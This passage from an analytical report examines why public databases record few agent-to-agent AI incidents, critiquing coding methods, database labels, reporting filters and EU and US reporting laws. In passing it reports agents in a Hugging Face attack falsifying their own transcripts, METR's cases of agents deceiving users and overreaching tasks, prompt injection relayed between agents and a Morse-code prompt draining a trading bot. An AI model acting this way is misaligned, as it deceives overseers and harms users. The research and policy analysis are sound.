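The rule would probably also count the attack on Hugging Face as a single-agent failure, even though it is the best-documented case of agents causing harm together. Telukunta and colleagues list restricted access to tools, and circuit breakers that shut down a misbehaving agent, among their single-agent controls. Either might have stopped OpenAI's agents before they found each other.

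This rule is sensible for a company deciding what to fix first, but it is a poor way to find out how often interaction matters. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that the rule itself pushes cases towards the first layer. They had predicted that a substantial share of failures would fall mainly under interaction or human oversight, and they report that the prediction failed.

The coding of the seven remaining cases implies that good controls on a single agent would not have stopped them, but some may not involve two AI systems. The paper gives three typical descriptions for this group. One is a prompt injection relayed from agent to agent, which clearly fits. Another, "orchestrator-driven multi-persona coordination", could mean one program running several fake identities. The third is a backlog of requests for remote confirmation, which sounds more like a queue than an exchange between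 agents. The true number of agent-to-agent incidents among the 62 could be lower than 7 or higher than 17.

### Language models as coders

Telukunta and colleagues used language models to do most of the coding. Claude Opus 4.8 read the sources for 363 candidate incidents and extracted the features of each failure, and an ordinary program then applied the rules. They ran the process twice with differently worded prompts, and the two runs disagreed on 16 candidates. Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

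Two prompts to the same model can easily share the same mistakes, as the paper notes, so the researchers also gave the original prompt to GPT-5.6. It disagreed with Claude on 32 candidates (kappa = 0.643). Telukunta settled the disagreements, which added 13 incidents. The team later removed one of them, so the collection grew from 50 to 62. About a fifth of the incidents were included only because the team used a second model.

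Both kappas mostly measure agreement on whether a candidate belonged in the study, because about 300 of the 363 did not. Claude and GPT-5.6 also disagreed mainly about this, particularly about whether a system was autonomous enough to count as an agent. So the kappas provide little evidence about how reliably a model can tell an interaction failure from a single-agent failure.

Agreement on the secondary layers was much worse, with an average score of 0.173. The score is the number of layers that both models listed divided by the number that either listed. For example, if one model lists oversight and operations and the other lists interaction and oversight, they share one layer out of three, which gives 0.33.

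Ten of the 17 interaction cases depend on these secondary codes, so the count of 17 is much less reliable than the count of 7. The paper bases its main conclusion on the higher count, arguing that there is an "Emergence Gap" between the 27 per cent of failures that involve interaction and the near absence of tools to manage it. Telukunta and colleagues released their program and coded data, so other researchers could have people recheck the 17 cases. That would take a few days at most and would be more useful than another round of model coding.

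### Labels in the AI Incident Database

In its review of May to July 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) lists 148 new incident numbers, ending at 1618. None of the database's main labels reliably identifies agent-to-agent events.

The closest label for agent-to-agent events comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Two annotators independently classify each incident, including whether the AI was interacting with another AI. According to the guidance on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, this happens "very rarely", and the two examples given are a conversation between chatbots and a crash between autonomous vehicles. The page has no count of the answers. Annotators who expect few cases may overlook some, particularly those involving trading and pricing programs, which resemble neither example.

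The database also displays labels from a taxonomy developed by MIT researchers. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page describes 23 subdomains of risk, and none covers interaction between AI systems. An automated process has applied these labels to 988 incidents. It placed 261 under AI safety, failures and limitations, and 253 of those (97 per cent) went into a single subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness", so that subdomain is mostly a catch-all.

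The Wikipedia bots that reverted each other's edits are among those 253. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 7* describes them as vandalism-removal bots caught in loops, although nearly all the reverts were routine work on redirects and language links. The entry has six press reports, mostly about the claim that the bots were fighting, and doesn't include Geiger and Halfaker's rebuttal. It also lists Wikipedia's editors and users as allegedly harmed, but CSET concludes in a note on the same page that nobody was harmed.

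The AI Incident Database's automated process classed the Flash Crash (*Incident 28*) as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and marked the harm as intentional. Those labels fit Navinder Sarao's spoofing but not the sale of 75,000 contracts, the activity of high-frequency traders or the withdrawal of market makers. The sources may explain the classification, since 16 of the entry's 30 reports date from 2015, the year prosecutors charged Sarao. Someone using these labels to study how algorithms interact would find the crash in the same category as romance scams and fake celebrity advertisements.

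The database's review of May to July also separates pricing algorithms from other cases in which automated systems respond to each other. It groups allegations about algorithmic price-setting and rents with job-applicant scoring and layoffs, which makes sense if the subject is economic harm.

### Searching by title

Incident titles are not much better than labels for identifying events that involve more than one agent. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page includes incident 1671, in which an OpenAI agent deleted most of the files in an investor's home directory in July 2026. The title names one agent, but the description also mentions a review sub-agent. Similarly, the title of incident 1719, from September, attributes the deletion of about 48,000 project files to Claude Code, but the description also mentions a sub-agent.

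A sub-agent is a separate agent that the main one starts to do part of a job, so both deletions may have involved two autonomous systems, though a researcher who read only the titles would have no reason to check. Whether they were agent-to-agent incidents depends on what passed between the agents. The interaction mattered if a reviewer approved a destructive command because it trusted the main agent's summary, but probably not if the sub-agent ran a bad command by itself.

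In June 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for incidents involving AI agents, using product names, the databases' "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles (*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026). They then checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search would have missed nearly 230 incidents.

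In a comparison of incidents with "agent" in the title, AIAAIC had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six appeared in both. A count from either database alone would therefore miss a large share of the known cases.

Wang and colleagues kept 695 incidents, more than ten times as many as Telukunta and colleagues. This collection cannot improve the count of interactions between agents, because it covers failures between agents and people. The researchers excluded 68 candidates in which the failure arose some other way, but those cannot serve as a count of agent-to-agent incidents either, because they include cases such as disputes over training data.

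A search of the OECD's monitor can return entries that sound relevant but report no particular event. The summary of *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* (2026), for example, describes research on interacting agents and a new platform on which agents manage identities and money. The entry is legitimate as a hazard, but including it in a count of incidents would inflate the total.

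### MIT's multi-agent category

MIT has since added a subdomain for multi-agent risks. *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson's slides for the US standards agency NIST, lists it as one of 24 subdomains. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses the newer list to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. *How is AI harming us?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reports that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents.

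The tracker has an interactive chart that breaks each domain down by subdomain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's written findings cover only the largest categories and include no figure for multi-agent risks. The initiative also warns readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative.

Even an exact figure from the chart would be hard to interpret, because the language model that classifies the incidents has to choose a single subdomain for each one. If two agents cooperated to defraud a customer, the model could label the case as fraud or as a multi-agent risk, but not both. As in the 62-incident study, choosing one main label can hide the interaction between agents. MIT is considering scoring each incident in every category, which would help.

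The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of how well language models classify incidents. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final answer for each. Eight language models classified the same incidents.

The two human labellers often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close answers, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU's AI Act. The best models matched the settled answers about as well as the two people had matched each other, except on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five sets of labels. It gave the same answer 94 per cent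 of the time when asked again, compared with 69 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Matching the judgements of people who only partly agree with each other is a modest achievement. The team also improved the instructions using the same ten incidents it used to measure the improvement, so the final scores are probably too favourable. The team plans to test the tracker on new incidents.

The test provides almost no evidence of how well models recognise agent-to-agent events. A model could do very well on it and still miss every multi-agent incident in the database, because only two of the ten test incidents came from the domain that contains multi-agent risks, and possibly neither was a multi-agent incident.

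### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry's labels look better suited to counting agent-to-agent events. In September 2026 it held 487 records, after Kumar and colleagues had merged duplicates among 602 candidates. Of the 487, 184 involved realised harm. The registry mostly covers systems built on generative AI, plus some robots and vehicles, so it excludes the older trading, pricing and Wikipedia bots.

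Each record lists which of twelve system parts the event directly involved, and one of the twelve is "multi-agent system". This label could apply to an attack on a team of agents that one company runs, even if no agent affected another. It might also miss events between two companies' agents that nobody designed as one system, such as a customer's agent dealing with an airline's. Kumar and colleagues don't report how many records have this label.

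The registry also uses codes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Two of them concern interaction:

- **Insecure inter-agent communication** means that someone injected, faked, replayed, intercepted or altered a message on its way between agents.
- **Cascading failures** means that a fault spread beyond its origin, across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet.

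The communication code is too narrow to count agent-to-agent incidents. In the AI Village, an agent invented a contact list and told others about it, but the code would not apply because nobody tampered with the agent's messages. The cascading code is too broad, because a fault that spreads from one session to the next may involve only one agent. Adding the two counts would not solve this, since a record can have several codes and could be counted twice. The 451 records that OWASP's list covers have 964 codes in total.

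Kumar and colleagues chart the number of records with each code but do not discuss the figures for these two. They warn against using any of the counts to estimate how common a mechanism is. A set of rules assigned all the codes for 175 records that no person had labeled before. One person made or settled the original labels, and a second reviewed them with the answers visible, so there is no measure of how often two people would independently agree.

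Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) suggests that a simple query of its data could test a claim such as "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents". Such a query would describe only the registry's own records, which depend heavily on who publishes reports. One security researcher's website is the leading source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Without those 75, the share of records involving realised harm rises from 24 to 31 per cent.

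The registry's owner also has a commercial interest in the results. Enkrypt AI holds the copyright, and the registry sorts records using the company's own list of agent risks. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer's security business could affect what they collect and how they label it. They planned a way for people to request corrections independently of the employer, but it was not running when they froze the data in September.

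A security company benefits if attacks on agents look common and serious. Some of the registry's design choices work against that interest, especially separating demonstrated attacks from realised harm. It also includes 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. Every record cites and quotes a source, so readers can check individual cases. The registry is therefore a good place to find agent-to-agent incidents, but someone would still have to read the records and apply a definition.

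### METR's list of agents that overstepped

METR, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, keeps a shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five cases involved both.

The sources are unusual for an incident list. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests of models, and two came from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use. Twenty-one of them came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's share may be large only because it publishes more detail about its models' misbehaviour.

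The list is also selective, because METR judged more than 100 solutions in its tests to be cheating but included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. METR does not score whether a second agent took part, so the 44 cases can't be converted into a count of agent-to-agent incidents. An agent can exceed its instructions with no other agent present, and two agents can cause harm together even when both follow their instructions.

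The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* still gave METR's total as 44. Counting the Hugging Face attack as one case would raise the total to 45, whereas counting each agent that took part would make it about 17 times as large. Before the July attack, METR also wrote in the list's summary that no agent had taken effective steps to erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs. During that attack, agents did falsify parts of their own transcripts.

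### Why MAST's failure rates are so much higher

MAST, a 2025 study of why teams of language-model agents fail, reports a very different figure, with failure rates of 41 to 87 per cent. Wang and colleagues note that MAST used execution traces, the step-by-step logs of agents attempting tasks, rather than reports of harm.

A failure in such a study is usually a task that the agents did not complete correctly. The researchers choose the tasks, so they can make them difficult, and they know how many attempts there were. If the agents write a program that fails its tests, their score drops, but no customer uses the program. The agents may also have failed because the task was too hard for the model, rather than because of how they worked together.

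Suppose a company gives a team of agents 10,000 tasks a month and half the attempts fail. Automatic checks catch 4,999 of those failures and the agents retry those tasks, but the checks miss one failure, which cancels a customer's order. The failure rate is 50 per cent, while the rate of harmful incidents is one in 10,000. A company with better agents and no checks could easily have a lower failure rate and more incidents.

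MAST's logs are useful for learning how agents misunderstand each other, and are far more detailed than news stories. But its percentages apply to particular systems on particular tasks, using models that are now old. They can't be compared with Telukunta and colleagues' 7 in 62, which is a share of known failures. Estimating how often interactions between agents harm someone would require counting both unreported losses and harmless interactions, and none of these collections records the harmless ones.

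## Why most agent-to-agent events never reach a database

Public collections of AI failures contain few agent-to-agent incidents. For example, Telukunta and colleagues traced only 7 of 62 agent failures mainly to interaction between agents. Such events may be common but mostly unreported, or they may still be rare. The databases alone can't show which is true, because neither an unreported event nor one that never happened leaves a record in them.

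### Six filters between an event and an entry

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that an event must pass, in order, to enter a public database:

1. **Detection:** the harm happens and someone can detect it.
2. **Attribution:** someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. **Recording:** someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
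4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches someone who reports it.
5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The first four are harder to pass when the harm comes from an interaction.

People usually notice an AI failure because a system malfunctions, for example by deleting a file or giving a wrong answer. An interaction between two systems can fail even when both work as their makers intended. Neither of the bots that priced *The Making of a Fly* malfunctioned, and Michael Eisen noticed them only because the price had passed $1.7 million.

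Attributing an incident to an interaction between agents requires someone to recognise that an AI system contributed and that the other party was also an AI system. Each operator usually sees only its own side of the exchange, partly by design. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that Google introduced in April 2025 so that agents from different companies can work together. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the standard, describes its principle of "opaque execution", under which agents exchange data and declare what they can do but don't expose their reasoning, memory or tools to each other. This protects companies, since an agent's reasoning may contain customer data or the highest price it would pay. But when something goes wrong, the only evidence each company has about the other agent is its messages. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 of its attackers' actions and still did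 not know that the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

Two operators also keep two sets of records, and either set can expire. If one company deletes transcripts after 30 days and the other notices an overpayment at the end of the quarter, the first company's half of the evidence is gone. Even records that survive may be hard to match. After the Flash Crash, regulators found that some sources shared no field for tracing an order.

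An incident usually becomes public only if someone chooses to disclose it. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared incidents from three public databases with companies' filings to the SEC, the US securities regulator. They had filings from before and after the event for 1,901 incidents. The company involved reported the incident itself in only 33 of these cases, or 1.7 per cent.

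That figure doesn't include blog posts or notices to customers. Filings have to cover only what a reasonable investor would consider important, so a company could lawfully leave out most of these incidents. But all 1,901 were already in public databases, so the companies had less to lose by mentioning them than by disclosing an event no outsider knew about.

After a bad deal between two agents, the company that gained has no reason to report it, and the company that lost would reveal its agent's weakness by doing so. The $47,000 loop became public through a start-up selling protection against such loops. Employees may also stay silent. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may deliberately hide AI use that their workplace has not approved. Someone who let a personal agent place an order without permission would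 probably rather absorb a small loss than explain it.

### An invented example

Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases at these filters "compound multiplicatively", but they describe the chances of inclusion only as high, moderate or low, without a figure for each filter. The figures below are invented to show how much the multiplication matters. Suppose 1,000 events happen, and each of the first four filters lets through either 60 or 30 per cent of the events that reach it.

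| Filter | Events left if 60% pass | Events left if 30% pass |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 600 | 300 |
| Attribution | 360 | 90 |
| Recording | 216 | 27 |
| Disclosure | 130 | 8 |

If single-agent failures had a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four filters and agent-to-agent failures had a 30 per cent chance, about 13 per cent of the first kind and less than 1 per cent of the second would reach the public record. Halving the chance at each filter reduces the final number by a factor of 16. Out of 1,000 failures of each kind, the record would contain about 130 single-agent failures and 8 agent-to-agent failures.

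A filter that requires something from both companies can easily pass fewer events than one that requires it from only one company. If each company keeps a usable log 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both do so only 36 per cent of the time.

Real events also differ in their chance of reaching a database. A spectacular loss may pass every filter easily, while a minor one may have almost no chance at any of them. The recorded events are therefore a small and unrepresentative sample.

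The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. Eight reported events could come from 1,000 if 30 per cent pass each of the four stages, or from only about 62 if 60 per cent do.

### Harm without a date

The scope filter excludes some harms no matter how well documented they are. Li and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and that AIAAIC also requires it to be "sudden". Harms that build up over months or years are therefore unlikely to appear in either.

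Interacting algorithms are particularly likely to cause gradual harm, because each algorithm's response to the other can be tiny. Margins at German petrol stations, for example, rose without any single date or purchase that anyone could report as an incident.

A lawsuit or an investigation can provide a date for a harm that develops slowly. Allmendinger and colleagues, following the AI Incident Database's practice, count an ongoing episode and any later lawsuits as one incident. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists one such case among the database's mid-2026 additions. Incident 1559 is an allegation that pricing software from the company Kalibrate enabled petrol stations in California to coordinate higher prices.

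The single-event rule is therefore less strict in practice than on paper. But the database dates the Kalibrate case to June 2022, about four years before adding it. The case also counts as one incident, the same as a delivery robot hitting a bus shelter, regardless of how many drivers overpaid or for how long.

### What English-language news picks up

Whether an incident enters a database depends heavily on what journalists cover and in which language. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC as they stood in May 2024. The most common sources in the AI Incident Database were all English-language outlets, led by the Guardian, and four named people had submitted about half of its incidents. In AIAAIC, 47 per cent of the incidents were from the United States.

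The AI Incident Database has since gained more contributors. Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors at the time of their study, and an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors come across an article about an incident and submit it, although some use alerts, searches and translation tools. Contributors will usually miss an event if no article is written about it.

Atherton, who works on the database, has tried to correct its language bias by searching Balkan news sources for incidents the database had missed. Reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election led to a search of older local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm happens, since they partly reflect what someone chose to research.

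The Kosovo search shows that the database can miss incidents even when local media have reported them. A dispute between two companies' purchasing agents is harder to find, because it may never make the news in any language. The OECD's automated monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, but it can miss such disputes too, because it also builds its entries from news articles.

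Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to favour acute, dramatic and novel harms with an obvious AI cause and a vocal English-speaking victim. Incident 1556, from May 2026, has several of these features and is one of the few recent entries that may involve two linked agents. Someone reportedly used a Morse code prompt to make a trading bot linked to Grok, the chatbot on X, transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. This was an agent-to-agent incident if the trading bot acted on something Grok wrote. An agent overpaying a supplier by 3 per cent would have none of the features that databases are expected to favour.

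### Perhaps there is little to report

The filters explain how events could go missing, but they don't show how many did, if any. Records may be scarce because agents run by different operators still rarely interact, or because their interactions do little harm.

In a 2026 survey cited in *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), 57 per cent of professionals said they had agents in production. But most agents seem to work for people rather than for other software. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 about agents in production or pilot use. Of the 67 systems for which it had an answer, 92.5 per cent mainly served humans.

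That leaves about five systems that mainly served other software, a category that includes a company's own internal services. Quite easily, none of the five may have dealt with another company's agents. The researchers recruited many respondents at AI events and through their own contacts, and they warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The survey is also more than a year old. But it agrees with what Reid and colleagues heard from companies in mid-2026, when deliberate connections between agents were still rare.

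Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for such connections on the public internet. An agent that uses the A2A standard can advertise itself with an agent card, a file that describes what the agent does and how to contact it. The researchers checked 36.1 million domains for a card at the standard address and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

This is the best available count of agents that strangers' agents can find, but it leaves out several kinds of contact. Companies that already do business with each other can exchange their agents' addresses privately. The search covered registered domains, so it presumably missed cards on subdomains such as agents.example.com. It would also miss a customer's agent that uses an ordinary website or chat window, which is how Reid and colleagues describe personal agents reaching companies. And a card shows only that an agent is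 available, not that another agent has contacted it.

### Counting payments between agents

Payment records are the closest thing to a public count of actual dealings between agents. The x402 protocol lets software pay for data or computing with each request, usually in USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar. The payments settle on a public ledger, so researchers can count them without asking any company for data.

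Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base network in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. The payments were worth only $44.1 million in total, an average of about 32 cents each. They classed 21 per cent of the payments as fictitious, because a wallet had paid itself or the money had circulated in a closed loop. Another 64 per cent moved between linked wallets. Only the remaining 15 per cent went to a recipient with no known link to the payer.

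Such payments are cheap to fake because intermediaries called facilitators cover the transaction fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that someone could reproduce the entire count for about $355,583 in fees. They conclude that the independent trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount that demonstrably reached a named service.

Even deciding which payments to count is hard. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the ledger as any other USDC transfer authorised in the same way. Ling and colleagues therefore counted only transfers handled by known facilitators. This removed less than 3 per cent of the transfers but cut their total value from $772 million to $44.1 million. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which used a shorter list of facilitators, found 11.64 million payments worth $639,049 on the same network.

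Even a genuine payment may not involve two agents. The ledger doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent controls the paying wallet, and the seller may be an ordinary data service that makes no decisions. The figures therefore can't establish how many agents deal with each other, but even their upper limit suggests that the independent trade on this network was small.

Small payments also suggest that the harms are small. If an agent pays 32 cents for data that never arrives, the loss is hardly worth reporting. Human supervision probably limits losses too. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68 per cent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. But large harms are difficult to hide. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack within days, and it would be surprising if many attacks on that scale had stayed secret.

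Rarity explains the lack of recorded incidents much better for language-model agents than for older algorithms. Trading programs and petrol-pricing software respond to each other constantly, but the databases contain few such cases because the losses are hard to see, too small individually to report, or outside the definition of an incident. There were probably few incidents between language-model agents run by different companies, at least until the end of 2025. The evidence for 2026 is weaker because the public counts miss private connections and customers' agents.

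### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing figure is an exposure count, the number of interactions between agents of different operators in a given period. If the count were small, the rarity of these interactions would explain most of the gap in the databases. A large count would rule out that explanation, but it would not show whether most interactions were harmless or most failures were hidden.

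Mengesha and colleagues show how much an exposure count can change the interpretation of incident numbers, using conversations in which people in the United States sought help from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from about 60 to 33 per cent.

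Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from 2 to 12, but the estimated harm grew by only about 70 per cent, and conversations became safer on average. The estimates are rough, since they assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They were possible only because OpenAI had published figures on how often such conversations happen and how its models respond. There seem to be no comparable public figures for interactions between agents.

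If exposure turned out to be high, someone would have to check a random sample of interactions for harm. They would need both companies' transcripts, because a bad bargain can look like an ordinary sale in one company's records. Finding losses that neither company had noticed would be strong evidence that the filters hide such losses. Finding none would be weaker evidence that they are rare. For example, if an auditor checked 3,000 interactions and found no harm, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. On a marketplace with 10 million interactions a year, that would still allow for up to 10,000 harmful ones.

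A deliberate search of one industry, like Atherton's search of Kosovo's media, would take less work. If it quickly found many cases in old invoices and customer complaints, the filters would be the better explanation, because the search would not have changed how often agents failed. A search that found nothing would be harder to interpret, since an invoice may not show that an agent was involved.

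The growth of the databases is hard to interpret by itself, because the number of entries will rise if agents interact more often, but also if journalists become more interested or a new law requires companies to report incidents. To separate these causes, researchers would need counts of how often agents interacted before and after the rise.

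## What reporting laws require when several AI systems are involved

So few incidents become public partly because companies can choose to stay silent, and a legal duty to report removes that choice. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have such duties for AI, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) nevertheless says that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI "breakouts". That is largely true in practice, because the duties cover few kinds of AI and only severe harms.

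| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious harm of four kinds | 15 days, or 10 or 2 for some events | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | No publication required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident", which the Act doesn't define for models | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities | No publication required |
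| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report from that office |

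### Is Article 73 in force?

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the authority that enforces product safety rules in the country where it happened. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the report is due within 15 days of the provider or operator becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

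Most AI systems are not high-risk under the Act. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system can be high-risk if it is used in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, or justice and democratic processes. AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, can also be high-risk.

Article 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the other rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73's date did not change because the postponement covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. Digital Policy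 Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists Article 73 as in force for AI in most regulated products.

However, the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk. Until it applies, a provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk, so Article 73 does not yet cover any system. This argument seems fairly strong, so the Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems may not bind anyone until December 2027, even though it is formally in force.

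The postponement clearly delays the duty of operators, which the Act calls deployers, to report serious incidents. Once that duty starts, an operator that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities. Until then, a provider may not hear about the harm, because the operator is usually the first to see it. Many older systems will also be exempt from the high-risk rules, which apply to a system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

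The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft instead and took comments until 7 November. In 2026 Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still described the guidance as a draft on a page that already gave the Omnibus's new dates, so the guidance does not seem to be final. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is unfinished, with bracketed dots in place of some examples.

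### One event, two reports

If two high-risk systems from different providers caused harm together, each provider would have to report separately, possibly to different authorities. Under the Omnibus, a company that builds both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system running on it usually reports to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. A company that builds on someone else's model reports to a national authority.

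The Commission could still connect the two reports, because national authorities must immediately notify it of every serious incident. But Article 73 doesn't require a provider to identify the other system, and the provider may not know what it was. OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered only by accident that they were investigating the same attack.

Article 73 bars a provider from altering its system before informing the authorities if the change could affect a later investigation of the causes. The draft guidance treats changes to log files as a warning sign. If only one of the two systems involved is high-risk, the rule protects only that system's records.

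Suppose an employer's recruitment system keeps rejecting qualified applicants because it misreads CVs written by a popular personal agent, and most of that agent's users belong to one ethnic group. Recruitment is a high-risk area, so the provider of the recruitment system would have to report the discrimination and preserve its system. The personal agent probably isn't high-risk, so its provider could delete its transcripts of those applications on its usual schedule.

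### The criticism of the draft guidance

In January 2026 Fernández Ashman and colleagues argued that the draft guidance isn't ready for incidents involving several agents. They said it assumes that each incident is a single occurrence caused by one system, and that it gives outsiders no way to report. Two of the three authors work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems interact.

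They also wrote, mistakenly, that the guidance would become legally binding in August 2026. Commission guidance explains how the Commission interprets the law, but only the Act binds companies, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret it.

#### One system

The Act defines a serious incident as a failure of "an AI system" that directly or indirectly causes one of the four kinds of harm. Although the wording is singular, that system doesn't have to be the only cause. Under the draft guidance, a failure is a cause if the harm would not have happened as it did without the failure, and secondary effects count.

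Two systems can both pass this test. When the manufacturer's and supplier's agents understood "deadline" differently, the production line would have kept running if either agent had shared the other's reading. Both misreadings caused the stoppage, so both providers would have to report it if their systems were high-risk and the harm serious enough. The draft also quotes the OECD's definition of an incident, which covers "one or more AI systems", and is meant to follow the OECD where possible. This is the best evidence that Fernández Ashman and colleagues go too far when they write that the draft assumes only one system will contribute.

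The reply is weaker when many systems are involved. If any one high-frequency trader had stayed out of the market on 6 May 2010, prices would probably still have collapsed. The draft's test therefore makes it hard to call any one firm's program a cause, even though together the programs made the crash worse. The phrase "in its concrete form" could still make each program a cause, since each firm's absence would have changed the exact prices, but a provider deciding whether it has to report is unlikely to read the phrase that broadly.

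Also, in all four of the draft's examples of indirect causation, a person or an organisation acts on one system's output, as when a doctor relies on a wrong analysis of a scan. The Commission could easily add an example in which a second AI system acts on the error.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue more convincingly that harm can emerge from an interaction even when no single system fails. The draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a function that doesn't perform as intended. Petrol-pricing software that learns to avoid price cuts is arguably doing what its buyers wanted. The draft does list "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident, but a company that sells software to improve margins would expect margins to rise.

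The draft also excludes harm that results from unexpected use or "unexpected errors by the system-users". If a customer's AI agent sends a company's system a strange request and harm follows, the provider might call this a user's error and not report it. The draft does not specify whether an AI agent can be a user in this sense.

#### One occurrence

The draft takes into account the scale of a harm and its "ripple effects", and one of its aims is to help authorities find harmful patterns early. But it has no rule for adding up small losses from many separate occurrences.

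The criticism is right about gradual harm, and the Act's two-day deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement" does not change that. The term covers unlawful acts that harm people's collective interests in several countries, but the draft guidance requires the infringement to be a serious incident as well. One version of the definition also requires the same operator to be responsible in at least three countries, and competing petrol stations have different operators.

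One example from Fernández Ashman and colleagues is less convincing. They argue that Article 73 would not clearly cover the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, because the attackers had split the work into harmless-looking tasks. But the campaign used Claude, a general-purpose model, and the draft expressly leaves incidents with the most capable general-purpose models to Article 55. Splitting the work makes such a campaign harder to detect, but it is less of an obstacle to reporting once a company knows what happened.

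#### Outsiders

The draft guidance gives duties to providers and operators but no reporting route to customers, researchers or whistleblowers. Article 85 of the Act partly fills this gap by letting any person or company complain to a market surveillance authority. The European Union's Omnibus allows the AI Office to use its investigative powers after such a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation.

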